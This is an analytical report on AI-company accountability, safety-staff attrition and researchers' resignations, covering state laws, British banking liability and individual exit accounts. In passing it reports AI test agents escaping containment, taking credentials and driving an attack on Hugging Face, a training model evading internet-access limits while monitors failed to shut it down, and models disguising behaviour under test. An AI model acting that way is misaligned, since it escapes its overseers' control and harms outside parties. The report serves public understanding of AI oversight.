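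An incident report would not have told the public much anyway, because the California Legislature's bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, exempts such reports from the state's public records law. Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That duty is more relevant to what went wrong in July, because the model that drove the attack was never meant for release.

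The clearest allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53 concern its paperwork. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group had made a similar complaint about an earlier model in February. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called that earlier alleged violation embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law*). The state has not publicly ruled on either allegation.

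California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September because of the attack and announced a subpoena on 1 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports of a US Federal Trade Commission investigation. It is unconfirmed whether Bonta is relying on SB 53 or on older laws.

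New York's law will add a second enforcer in January, and Illinois has also passed a law. All three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so they are unlikely to change who inside a company is held responsible for a failure.

Older laws may reach further. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena under consumer protection law in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The title names Altman, but the subpoena seeks records from OpenAI. It defines the company to include employees, officers and board members (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), which widens the search for documents without making those people liable. Florida had already sued both OpenAI and Altman in June, before the incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with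 sweeping probe from massive coalition*. American states that pursue an individual at an AI company seem more likely to choose the famous chief executive than the head of safety.

### How outsiders grade governance

Public grades put some pressure on companies where the law doesn't. The best-known are in the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, from public documents and a questionnaire. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas, one of which was governance and accountability. Anthropic did best in that area, and no company got an overall grade above C+.

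The governance grade depends on factors such as a company's legal structure and the quality of its whistleblowing policy. These are sensible criteria that outsiders can check, but a company could score well on all of them and still have nobody in charge of containing its test models. The December 2025 grades also came too early to reflect how OpenAI handled the July incident. It would be easy to add an indicator for whether a company has named an executive responsible for each major risk, and this would show more about accountability than most of the policies do.

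The grades also depend on the panel's judgement, and experts may disagree about, for example, how much credit Anthropic deserves for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The institute's campaigning also gives companies an excuse to dismiss a bad grade. The index is most useful for comparing companies' written commitments.

### Personal responsibility in British banks

Britain has tried a more direct approach in finance. After the financial crisis, regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility had been spread across so many committees that no one was clearly accountable for a failure. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a regulator must approve each of a bank's top managers before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

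A regulator can take action against a manager if it proves three things:

1. The bank broke a rule.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

A failure alone is therefore not enough to hold a manager responsible. The original plan required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

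The case most similar to an AI company's situation involved a computer system at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many couldn't use their accounts properly. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a closely related rule with the same "reasonable steps" standard. They found that he had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without adequately checking the basis for that assurance.

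If OpenAI had a named executive responsible for containment under a similar rule, a regulator would probably ask why the monitoring didn't cover these tests, whether there was a working route for the May warning, and what evidence the executive saw before the tests restarted. The executive could reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defence for the original escape but a weaker one for the restart, because by then the agents had already caused an outage and taken credentials they should not have had.

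The regime also covers turnover. British banks must make sure a new senior manager gets the information needed to do the job, and they can't leave a required responsibility unassigned. Under such rules, OpenAI would at least have had to record who was doing the work while it had no head of preparedness.

Regulators have fined few managers under these rules, so it is hard to tell how much difference the threat of punishment has made. In 2020, most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, that the regime had improved behaviour, but they were unlikely to tell their regulator otherwise. The written statements may be doing more good than the fines.

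### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

American authorities have pursued two security chiefs, with very different results.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and nobody told the Commission. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, although trial evidence showed that Sullivan had told him about it.

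Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about how good its security was. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024. The Commission dropped the rest in November 2025, and Brown paid no penalty after two years as a defendant.

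Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach, and the claims against Brown were about what the company had told investors; neither case was about doing security work badly. An AI safety leader in the United States therefore runs a much greater legal risk by concealing a failed test than by designing a poor one. This gives safety leaders a good reason to be honest about problems they know of, but it could also make some of them less keen to look for new ones.

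### Would personal liability help?

A safety leader who is personally liable has an argument that a chief executive can't easily dismiss. She can refuse to sign off because a regulator could fine her, which is a legal objection rather than an opinion about the schedule, and the company's lawyers will probably take her side. She also has a reason to put her requests for staff and monitoring in writing, since those records would be her best evidence that she took reasonable steps. If a refusal is recorded too, the person who refused has to consider how it will look later.

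Holding a safety leader personally liable could also offset some of the conflict of interest that comes with owning shares in the company. The threat of a large fine or a ban from senior posts would give her a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the share price.

The case against is also strong. Very few people can do these jobs, most of them have other well-paid options, and turnover is already high. Some good candidates would refuse the extra risk. Others would accept it but protect themselves by ordering unnecessary tests and withholding approval until several committees had agreed. AI companies have produced no direct evidence of how large these effects would be. British banks have still managed to fill their senior posts, but they can recruit from a far bigger pool of experienced risk managers.

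Unfairness is a bigger problem. If the law punished OpenAI's head of safety for a bad launch, the chief executive could ignore her advice and still have someone to blame. Sullivan was guilty, but his case is still a warning, because the only executive who went on trial did not run the company.

Liability should fall on whoever has the power to decide. For a release at OpenAI, that is the chief executive or whoever he designates. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could fairly share liability with the chief executive if the officer can refuse a release without losing the job. A safety adviser without that power should be held responsible only for giving honest and competent advice. For a test like the one in July, the natural choice is whoever can approve a restart, and OpenAI's new rules ought to make it possible to identify that person.

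## How many safety staff leave, and is the number unusual?

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to publish how many of its safety staff leave. Outsiders rely on a former employee's estimate, journalists' lists and two datasets compiled from public information. This evidence suggests that unusually many people left one part of OpenAI in 2024, but it doesn't show that safety staff in general leave faster than other AI researchers.

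### Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI

The best-known figure, now more than two years old, comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He described the departures during 2024 as slow and steady, with people "individually giving up".

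Kokotajlo was probably counting colleagues he knew. Goldman's article includes no list of the 30, no exact start date and no rule for who belonged to the group. It names eight people who had recently left, plus Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the roughly 14 departures, so his estimate is at least plausible. But rounding matters in such a small group. If it actually shrank from 28 to 17, 39% had left, and if it shrank from 33 to 15, 55% had.

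It is also unclear how he counted people who changed jobs inside OpenAI. He told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. If the 16 included any new hires, more than 14 of the original group had gone.

OpenAI could have corrected the figure, but its spokesperson instead told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. The lack of a correction is weak evidence for Kokotajlo's estimate, since companies often refuse to discuss staff numbers even when the numbers are good.

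Two months later, Meyer (2024) broadened the claim in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on AGI, but OpenAI employed others to make its existing models safe. If there were 100 of these others and none left, the same 14 departures would be 11% of the safety staff.

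Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, and OpenAI has closed or merged several of the teams involved. The nearest thing to an update is a rough count of safety staff at the leading companies, made in March by Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI probably employs more safety staff than in 2024, but most of the jump from 16 to 200 must come from a change of definition, and Olson's definition isn't public.

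### What the datasets measure

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of employees at several companies were still there after two years. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Two-year retention figures are easier to interpret as a steady yearly rate of leaving. If 18% of OpenAI's staff leave each year, 82% remain after one year and 82% of those, or 67% of the original group, remain after two. The same calculation gives yearly rates of leaving of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 20% at Meta.

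These figures cover all staff, from recruiters to researchers, and they are old. The Anthropic employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) instead described them as people "hired over the last two years", which would be a mostly different group, many of whom had hardly had time to leave. LinkedIn profiles can also be wrong or out of date. The Meta figure covers the whole company, which laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023, so many of those who left may have been laid off.

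SignalFire invests in AI start-ups, promotes its dataset as an advantage over other investors, and praises Anthropic's culture at some length in the same report, so it isn't a neutral source either. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them.

SignalFire (2026), a follow-up report published in June, has no new retention figures for the AI companies, but it puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, at about 9%. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 18% because it includes engineers who have been in their jobs for many years. The 18% covers people over their first two years, when they are usually more likely to leave.

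The best recent numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people joined each company for every person who left. The table shows these ratios beside SignalFire's figures.

| Company | Still there after two years (all staff, 2025 report) | Implied attrition per year | Arrivals per departure (researchers and engineers) | Average yearly growth since 2022 (researchers and engineers) |
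|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | – |

Arrivals per departure is an awkward measure because a company can improve it simply by hiring faster. Zeki's growth figures help to separate hiring from departures. If OpenAI started 2025 with 1,000 researchers and engineers and grew by 97%, its average rate, it would end the year with 970 more. At 5.7 arrivals per departure, that means hiring about 1,176 people and losing about 206, or 14% of the average number employed during the year. For Anthropic, the same method gives only about 4%.

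These estimates are rough because they combine a one-year ratio with average growth over several years. If OpenAI's growth had slowed to 50% in 2025, its attrition would be below 9%. The method is even less suitable for DeepMind, whose ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in 2026.

Still, both datasets show that Anthropic retains a larger share of its staff than OpenAI or any other company they cover. SignalFire's high retention figure for DeepMind is probably out of date. Safety staff may not follow the same pattern, though. Zeki groups safety researchers with other technical researchers and excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its figures miss most safety leaders and policy staff.

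Short tenure can also look like high turnover. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Kedrosky attributes this to the company's youth and fast hiring. Fast hiring alone could produce that median, because a company that grows by 152% a year doubles in about nine months, so half its staff would have been there for less than nine months even if nobody had left.

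### Could chance explain 14 departures out of 30?

Suppose each of 30 people has a 15% chance of leaving within a year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. On average, 4.5 of them will leave. The chance that exactly *k* leave is

C(30, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(30 − *k*),

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Adding up the results for 14 or more departures gives about 4 in 100,000.

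With an 18% chance of leaving, which matches SignalFire's figure for OpenAI, the probability rises to about 3 in 10,000. That is still very low, but it is almost eight times as high, so small errors in the assumed rate matter a lot. The losses Kokotajlo described also happened over at most eight months, which makes them harder to explain by ordinary turnover.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that people decide separately. Colleagues share a manager, hear the same news and get offers from the same rivals. Suppose the 30 people belong to six groups of five, and the members of each group either all stay or all leave, with a 15% chance of leaving. At least three groups would then have to leave for there to be 14 or more departures. The chance of that is about 5%, more than a thousand times higher than before. Real colleagues' decisions are less closely linked than this, so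 the true figure is probably between the two.

People noticed this group because it had lost so many members, not because they had chosen it in January 2024 and followed it from then on. If 20 such teams each had that 5% chance of losing as many people in a year, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them did. An observer could raise that chance further by choosing the start date and deciding who counted as part of the team after seeing who had left.

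The losses at OpenAI were probably still unusual, even though group decisions help explain how so many people could leave at once. Outsiders would want to know if several researchers left together because they had all lost confidence in the company, but the calculation can't distinguish that from a group following a popular manager to a better-paid job.

### A count, a share and a change in team size

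The same 14 departures can lead to different headlines. The first three cases in the table are hypothetical companies that each lose 14 safety staff in a year. In the fourth, 14 people move to other teams and nobody leaves the company.

| Case | Safety staff at the start | Departures from the company | Share of starting staff who left | Safety staff at the end | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
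| No replacements | 30 | 14 | 47% | 16 | −47% |
| 20 new hires | 30 | 14 | 47% | 36 | +20% |
| Broader definition, 40 new hires | 200 | 14 | 7% | 226 | +13% |
| 14 transfers to other teams | 30 | 0 | 0% | 16 | −47% |

A critic could report "14 safety researchers quit" in each of the first three cases, but in two of them the company could truthfully say that its safety team was growing. The share who left is more useful for judging whether people were unhappy, while the change in team size is more useful for judging how much work the team can do. Neither number measures what a company loses if it replaces experienced researchers with newcomers.

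The fourth case resembles the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, whose staff moved to other groups when Miles Brundage left. An attrition rate would count only his departure, even though the team no longer existed.

The length of the period also matters. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, which described DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left the company. That is 45%, close to Kokotajlo's 47%. But the paper came out in 2021, so those departures were spread over about five years, or roughly 11% a year.

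### Why OpenAI dominates the headlines

If Olson's rough numbers are right, OpenAI employs more than half the safety staff at the four companies, so it would account for about half the departures even if staff left each company at the same rate.

A group of 200 also loses people through ordinary turnover. At 9% a year it would lose 18, and at 18% it would lose 36, which is between about 7 and 15 over five months. In the five months since July 2026, at least eight people in or close to safety work have publicly left OpenAI: Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal, Bakalar, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers. Their seniority is more worrying than their number. The list is also surely incomplete, because newspapers rarely report it when junior engineers resign.

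Press tallies also mix different kinds of events. In July 2026, Gizmodo published a timeline of safety leaders leaving OpenAI, "loosely defined", and its writer admitted that details might be missing. It lists Leike's resignation and the closure of the Superalignment team separately, although they were parts of the same episode. It also includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, a field that Kokotajlo's count would probably have left out. The timeline fairly shows that OpenAI keeps changing its safety leadership, but readers can't calculate an attrition rate from it.

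Journalists also use "safety resignation" for anyone who quits over safety, whatever their job was. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. But Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. He therefore counts as someone who left because of safety concerns, but not towards the attrition rate for safety staff. That rate should include safety researchers who quietly join a rival, even though the news may never report their departures.

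Weeks in which several safety researchers leave also get more coverage than weeks in which they all stay. For example, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) grouped departures from OpenAI and Anthropic that came within days of each other in February.

Tallies of departures rarely subtract people who come back. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her new job is on AI systems that help improve later ones, so she may not be rejoining the safety staff.

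AI researchers in general change jobs often, according to the same article. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving. Nolan reports that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Safety staff have many of the same skills and job offers, so some would leave even if they were satisfied with their employer's approach to safety.

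Press coverage therefore probably overstates OpenAI's share of safety departures and misses many departures altogether. DeepMind seems to appear much less often in these stories, although its researchers have been leaving in large numbers. Its safety staff may be unusually content, or fewer of them may announce their exits, but there is no good public evidence for either explanation.

### What a company would need to publish

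US securities rules make listed companies report how many people they employ, but not how many leave a particular team. Anthropic's arrival on the stock market therefore won't settle the question by itself. A useful yearly statement from any frontier AI company would include:

- who counts as safety staff, and how many there were in each main team at the start and end of the year;
- how many people joined from outside, and how many transferred in or out;
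- how many left the company, with resignations and dismissals shown separately;
- how senior the leavers were and how long they had worked there, in broad bands;
- the same figures for all research staff.

The number of safety staff at the start of the year, plus hires and transfers in, minus departures and transfers out, should equal the number at the end. A company could still redraw its teams, but anyone could see how much of the change in numbers came from doing so, especially if the company restated the previous year's figures under the new definition.

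It would take several years of figures to show whether safety staff really leave more often than their colleagues, unless the difference were very large. If 200 people each had a 15% chance of leaving every year, the number of departures in a single year could easily fall anywhere from 20 to 40 by chance.

Companies can reasonably object that publishing these figures would compromise privacy. In a team as small as Mission Alignment, which had seven members, colleagues could easily work out who had resigned and who had been dismissed. Companies could avoid this by combining the figures for small teams and publishing them once a year. The fear that rivals would use the figures to recruit staff is less convincing, because rivals already seem to know which people to approach.

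## Why do safety staff leave?

Safety staff who publicly explain their resignations mostly say they no longer trusted their employer, or the whole industry, to be careful enough. Some say they could do more good from outside. Hardly any mention money or tiredness, although both probably contribute to many departures that nobody writes about.

Seven explanations cover most cases, and each would leave evidence that outsiders could look for.

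| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Loss of trust in leaders | The leaver points to a broken promise or a particular decision, and colleagues or documents confirm it |
| Too few resources or too little influence | Managers refused requests for staff or computing power, or overruled advice |
| Limits on publishing | The company blocked or delayed papers, and the leaver publishes more afterwards |
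| Belief that outside work does more good | The next job is at a nonprofit, university or government body, often for less pay |
| A better offer elsewhere | The leaver moves quickly to a rival, with higher rank or pay |
| Exhaustion | Long hours or sick leave come before the exit, and a break follows it |
| Wealth that makes work optional | Exits cluster just after shares vest or the company lets staff sell them |

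One person can fit several rows. A researcher might lose trust in her managers because they refused her computing power, wait until her shares vest, and then accept a rival's offer. It would be most useful to know which of these factors, if removed, would have kept her in the job, but public accounts rarely cover that.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test large models, so the promise helped OpenAI recruit them.

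Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never come close to providing 20%.

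The wording of OpenAI's promise let it choose when to give the team computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 50,000 AI chips in July 2023. The team might have expected to use 10,000 of them for the whole four years, but OpenAI could also have provided very little at first and made up the total in the last year. Even if the team had 10,000 chips throughout, that would be only 5% of the company's computing power once it had 200,000. Leike's team could therefore have been short of chips before OpenAI had technically broken its promise. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so there is no way to tell whether it would have kept the promise over the full four years.

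Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. Leike's account is one of the best supported, because he made a specific complaint and other people backed it up. His move to Anthropic to lead the same kind of research is also consistent with wanting better conditions for the work rather than a different career.

Two other members of OpenAI's safety staff gave related reasons that year. William Saunders, who had spent three years on its alignment teams (*Principles for the AGI Race*), said he didn't want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). Daniel Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He was prepared to give up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise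 the company (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI exodus*, 2024).

### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

Brundage gave much milder reasons for leaving in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he says he wanted to work on industry-wide problems, publish more freely and be more independent. He accepted that a company needs some control over what its staff publish, but OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy. OpenAI said it supported his decision.

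Brundage's departure fits two of the seven explanations, limits on publishing and a belief that outside work does more good. A better offer doesn't fit, since a policy nonprofit would almost certainly pay him less than OpenAI. He also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. He may well have meant it, but people who hope to influence AI companies from outside have a reason to stay on good terms with them, so a polite farewell is only weak evidence that they were content.

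In January 2025, Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, publicly called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Leike could hope to get more chips by changing employers, but Adler's complaint would have applied at any other frontier AI company.

### Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In his farewell letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He came closest when he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) adds that he felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", worried about more than AI, and planned to study poetry.

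A reader could take this as distrust of Anthropic's leaders, as exhaustion, or as a change of direction that had little to do with his employer. In the quoted passages, he doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a particular promise, so a journalist has nothing to check. The passages are decent evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise at a company known for caution, but a reader can learn little from them about what the company did.

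### Google DeepMind and xAI

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has published the most detailed account of leaving Google DeepMind. It concerns weapons more than runaway AI. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes spending months trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon deal that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He asked many senior people with a reputation for caring about AI ethics to act, but nearly all declined, and Google signed the deal.

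Turner bases his loss of trust on the public record. In 2018, DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis says the company's principles haven't changed. But Turner points out in a shorter version of the essay that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons ban from Google's AI Principles.

In an article for Transformer, an AI policy publication, Turner also argues that staying brings little influence. He asks when respected safety staff could ever win a binding condition if they could not get one into this deal. But the deal was a hard test of their influence because a government was pressing for it. The same people may have much more say over how DeepMind tests a model.

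Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, also of Google DeepMind, spoke publicly about their resignations in September 2026. Engels, who had worked on its AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'*, 2026). Chughtai said that progress in AI may be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). Like Adler's, their warnings concern the speed of the whole field.

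Nobody from xAI's safety staff seems to have published a comparable account. Entrepreneur lists xAI among the companies that people left with public warnings in early 2026. But Olson counted only two or three safety staff there, so there would be very few accounts even if all of them were unhappy.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson led safety transparency at OpenAI. His team wrote the "system cards", long public reports on how the company trained and tested each major model and what risks remained. He was the main author of the current Preparedness Framework, according to QbitAI's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He therefore saw the evidence behind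 many release decisions.

The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026. Its argument starts from what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argues that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Both passages appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

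Invented numbers help to show when Robinson would be right. If each of his 12 launches had carried a 5% risk of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would have been 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A company can lower the risk with each launch by learning from its mistakes. But if the damage a failure could do doubles with every new model, the company has to halve the chance of failure each time to keep the average harm per launch level. If it cuts the chance by 30%, the average harm rises by 40%, because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Robinson in effect believes that capability is growing faster than OpenAI learns, but nobody seems to have measured either rate well enough to prove it.

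Robinson's evidence includes the break-in at Hugging Face and a later failure that OpenAI reported itself. After the company had strengthened its controls, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. According to ifanr's Chinese summary of the essay, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), the monitoring system warned staff but didn't automatically shut the model down as OpenAI had designed it to. The second failure supports his argument more strongly, because OpenAI had already had a chance to learn from the first. A defender of the company could answer that the alarm did reach someone, so OpenAI had learned something.

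Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, on the near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argues that if Christiano is right, "the time for trial and error is over", because a company may not get another chance after the worst kind of error.

Bot Mutiny reports that he wants frontier AI companies to copy nuclear plants and airports, which plan slowly and use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. If the layers fail independently, three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss only one in a thousand. The company loses most of that benefit if a single wrong setting can switch off all three. According to ifanr, Anthropic has admitted accidentally turning off its own protections through a configuration error.

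The comparison is less convincing when it comes to how well engineers understand their systems. Nuclear engineers can calculate fairly precisely how a reactor will behave, while Robinson himself calls the AI industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". He adds that researchers have no complete definition of alignment, and that models may recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. Copying an airline's procedures would not solve these problems, so he also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models.

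Aviation also became safe partly through trial and error, by investigating crashes and keeping excellent records. But the industry could survive its crashes and learn from them. Robinson's argument depends only on the worst AI accident being much harder to recover from than a plane crash.

One of Robinson's complaints is that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He can't have met everyone, but he coordinated the safety reports, so he would probably have come across such specialists if they had much influence. This complaint would be easy to act on, since OpenAI could hire people with that experience within months.

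Robinson admits that "perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for changes to staffing and culture. He says he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. This powerlessness is unusual in that he doesn't describe a manager refusing him anything. He concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company. His essay also says the problem goes deeper than rules and laws, which is consistent with that conclusion if outside pressure is what would make a company change its culture.

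Many online readers focused on Robinson's money. ifanr reports that some joked about people who find their conscience once their shares have vested, and that one proposed requiring anyone who writes such a post to disclose their holdings. Robinson also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone. Disclosing shareholdings is a good idea, but Robinson's wealth is irrelevant to whether OpenAI employs any aviation safety experts.

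### OpenAI's reply and the case for gradual release

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He cited tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and better live monitoring.

The company could point to recent examples. It had paused training in August, and in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had also proposed the kind of safety case that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI and Robinson seem to agree on much of what should happen, but they disagree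 about whether the present organisation can do it. Pusateri's statement didn't address Robinson's point about missing expertise.

OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* makes a serious case for releasing models gradually. OpenAI expects AI to improve through a series of systems rather than in one leap, so people can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. Testers can't foresee everything that millions of users will try. Gradual release also gives schools, governments and security teams time to adapt. If a company kept its models private for three years and then released the latest, everyone else would face a much larger change with much less experience.

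Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praises the clarity of OpenAI's document but strongly disagrees with several of its key assumptions. Gradual release works as a safety method only if failures are visible, people can recover from them, and lessons from one model apply to the next. It worked reasonably well for problems such as chatbots giving offensive answers. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would make failures harder to see, and an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to recover.

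An unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally drove the Hugging Face break-in, so neither side's argument about releases really covers it. OpenAI was learning by trial and error in its own research, and another company suffered the damage. OpenAI could keep releasing well-tested products in small steps and still apply something like nuclear standards to training and internal tests. That would answer Robinson's strongest objection and keep the main benefits of gradual release.

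### People who share the worry and stay

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on training models, not safety, but two members of its safety staff replied to him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

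Both men stayed, so believing strongly that AI is dangerous can't by itself explain why people resign. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Far fewer have publicly resigned over the same fear.

Those who leave and those who stay probably disagree mostly about whether their presence helps. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger says he believes Anthropic "is trying its best", though it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the company will build the technology anyway, he can reasonably want careful people working there. Coxon thinks this reasoning keeps the race going. Each could be right about his own job, since a gifted alignment researcher may be harder to replace than another person who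 trains models.

Staff sometimes stay for ordinary reasons too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on a two-year leave from his university to work with the Superalignment team when Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited him, left OpenAI. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he explains that his leave was due to end that summer anyway, and that he would use the remaining months to push for watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that software can identify it.

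It is rarer for safety staff to return to a company they left. Lilian Weng is the clearest example, but her new job at OpenAI may not be in safety, so her return is only weak evidence that she approves of its safety work.

### Eight accounts compared

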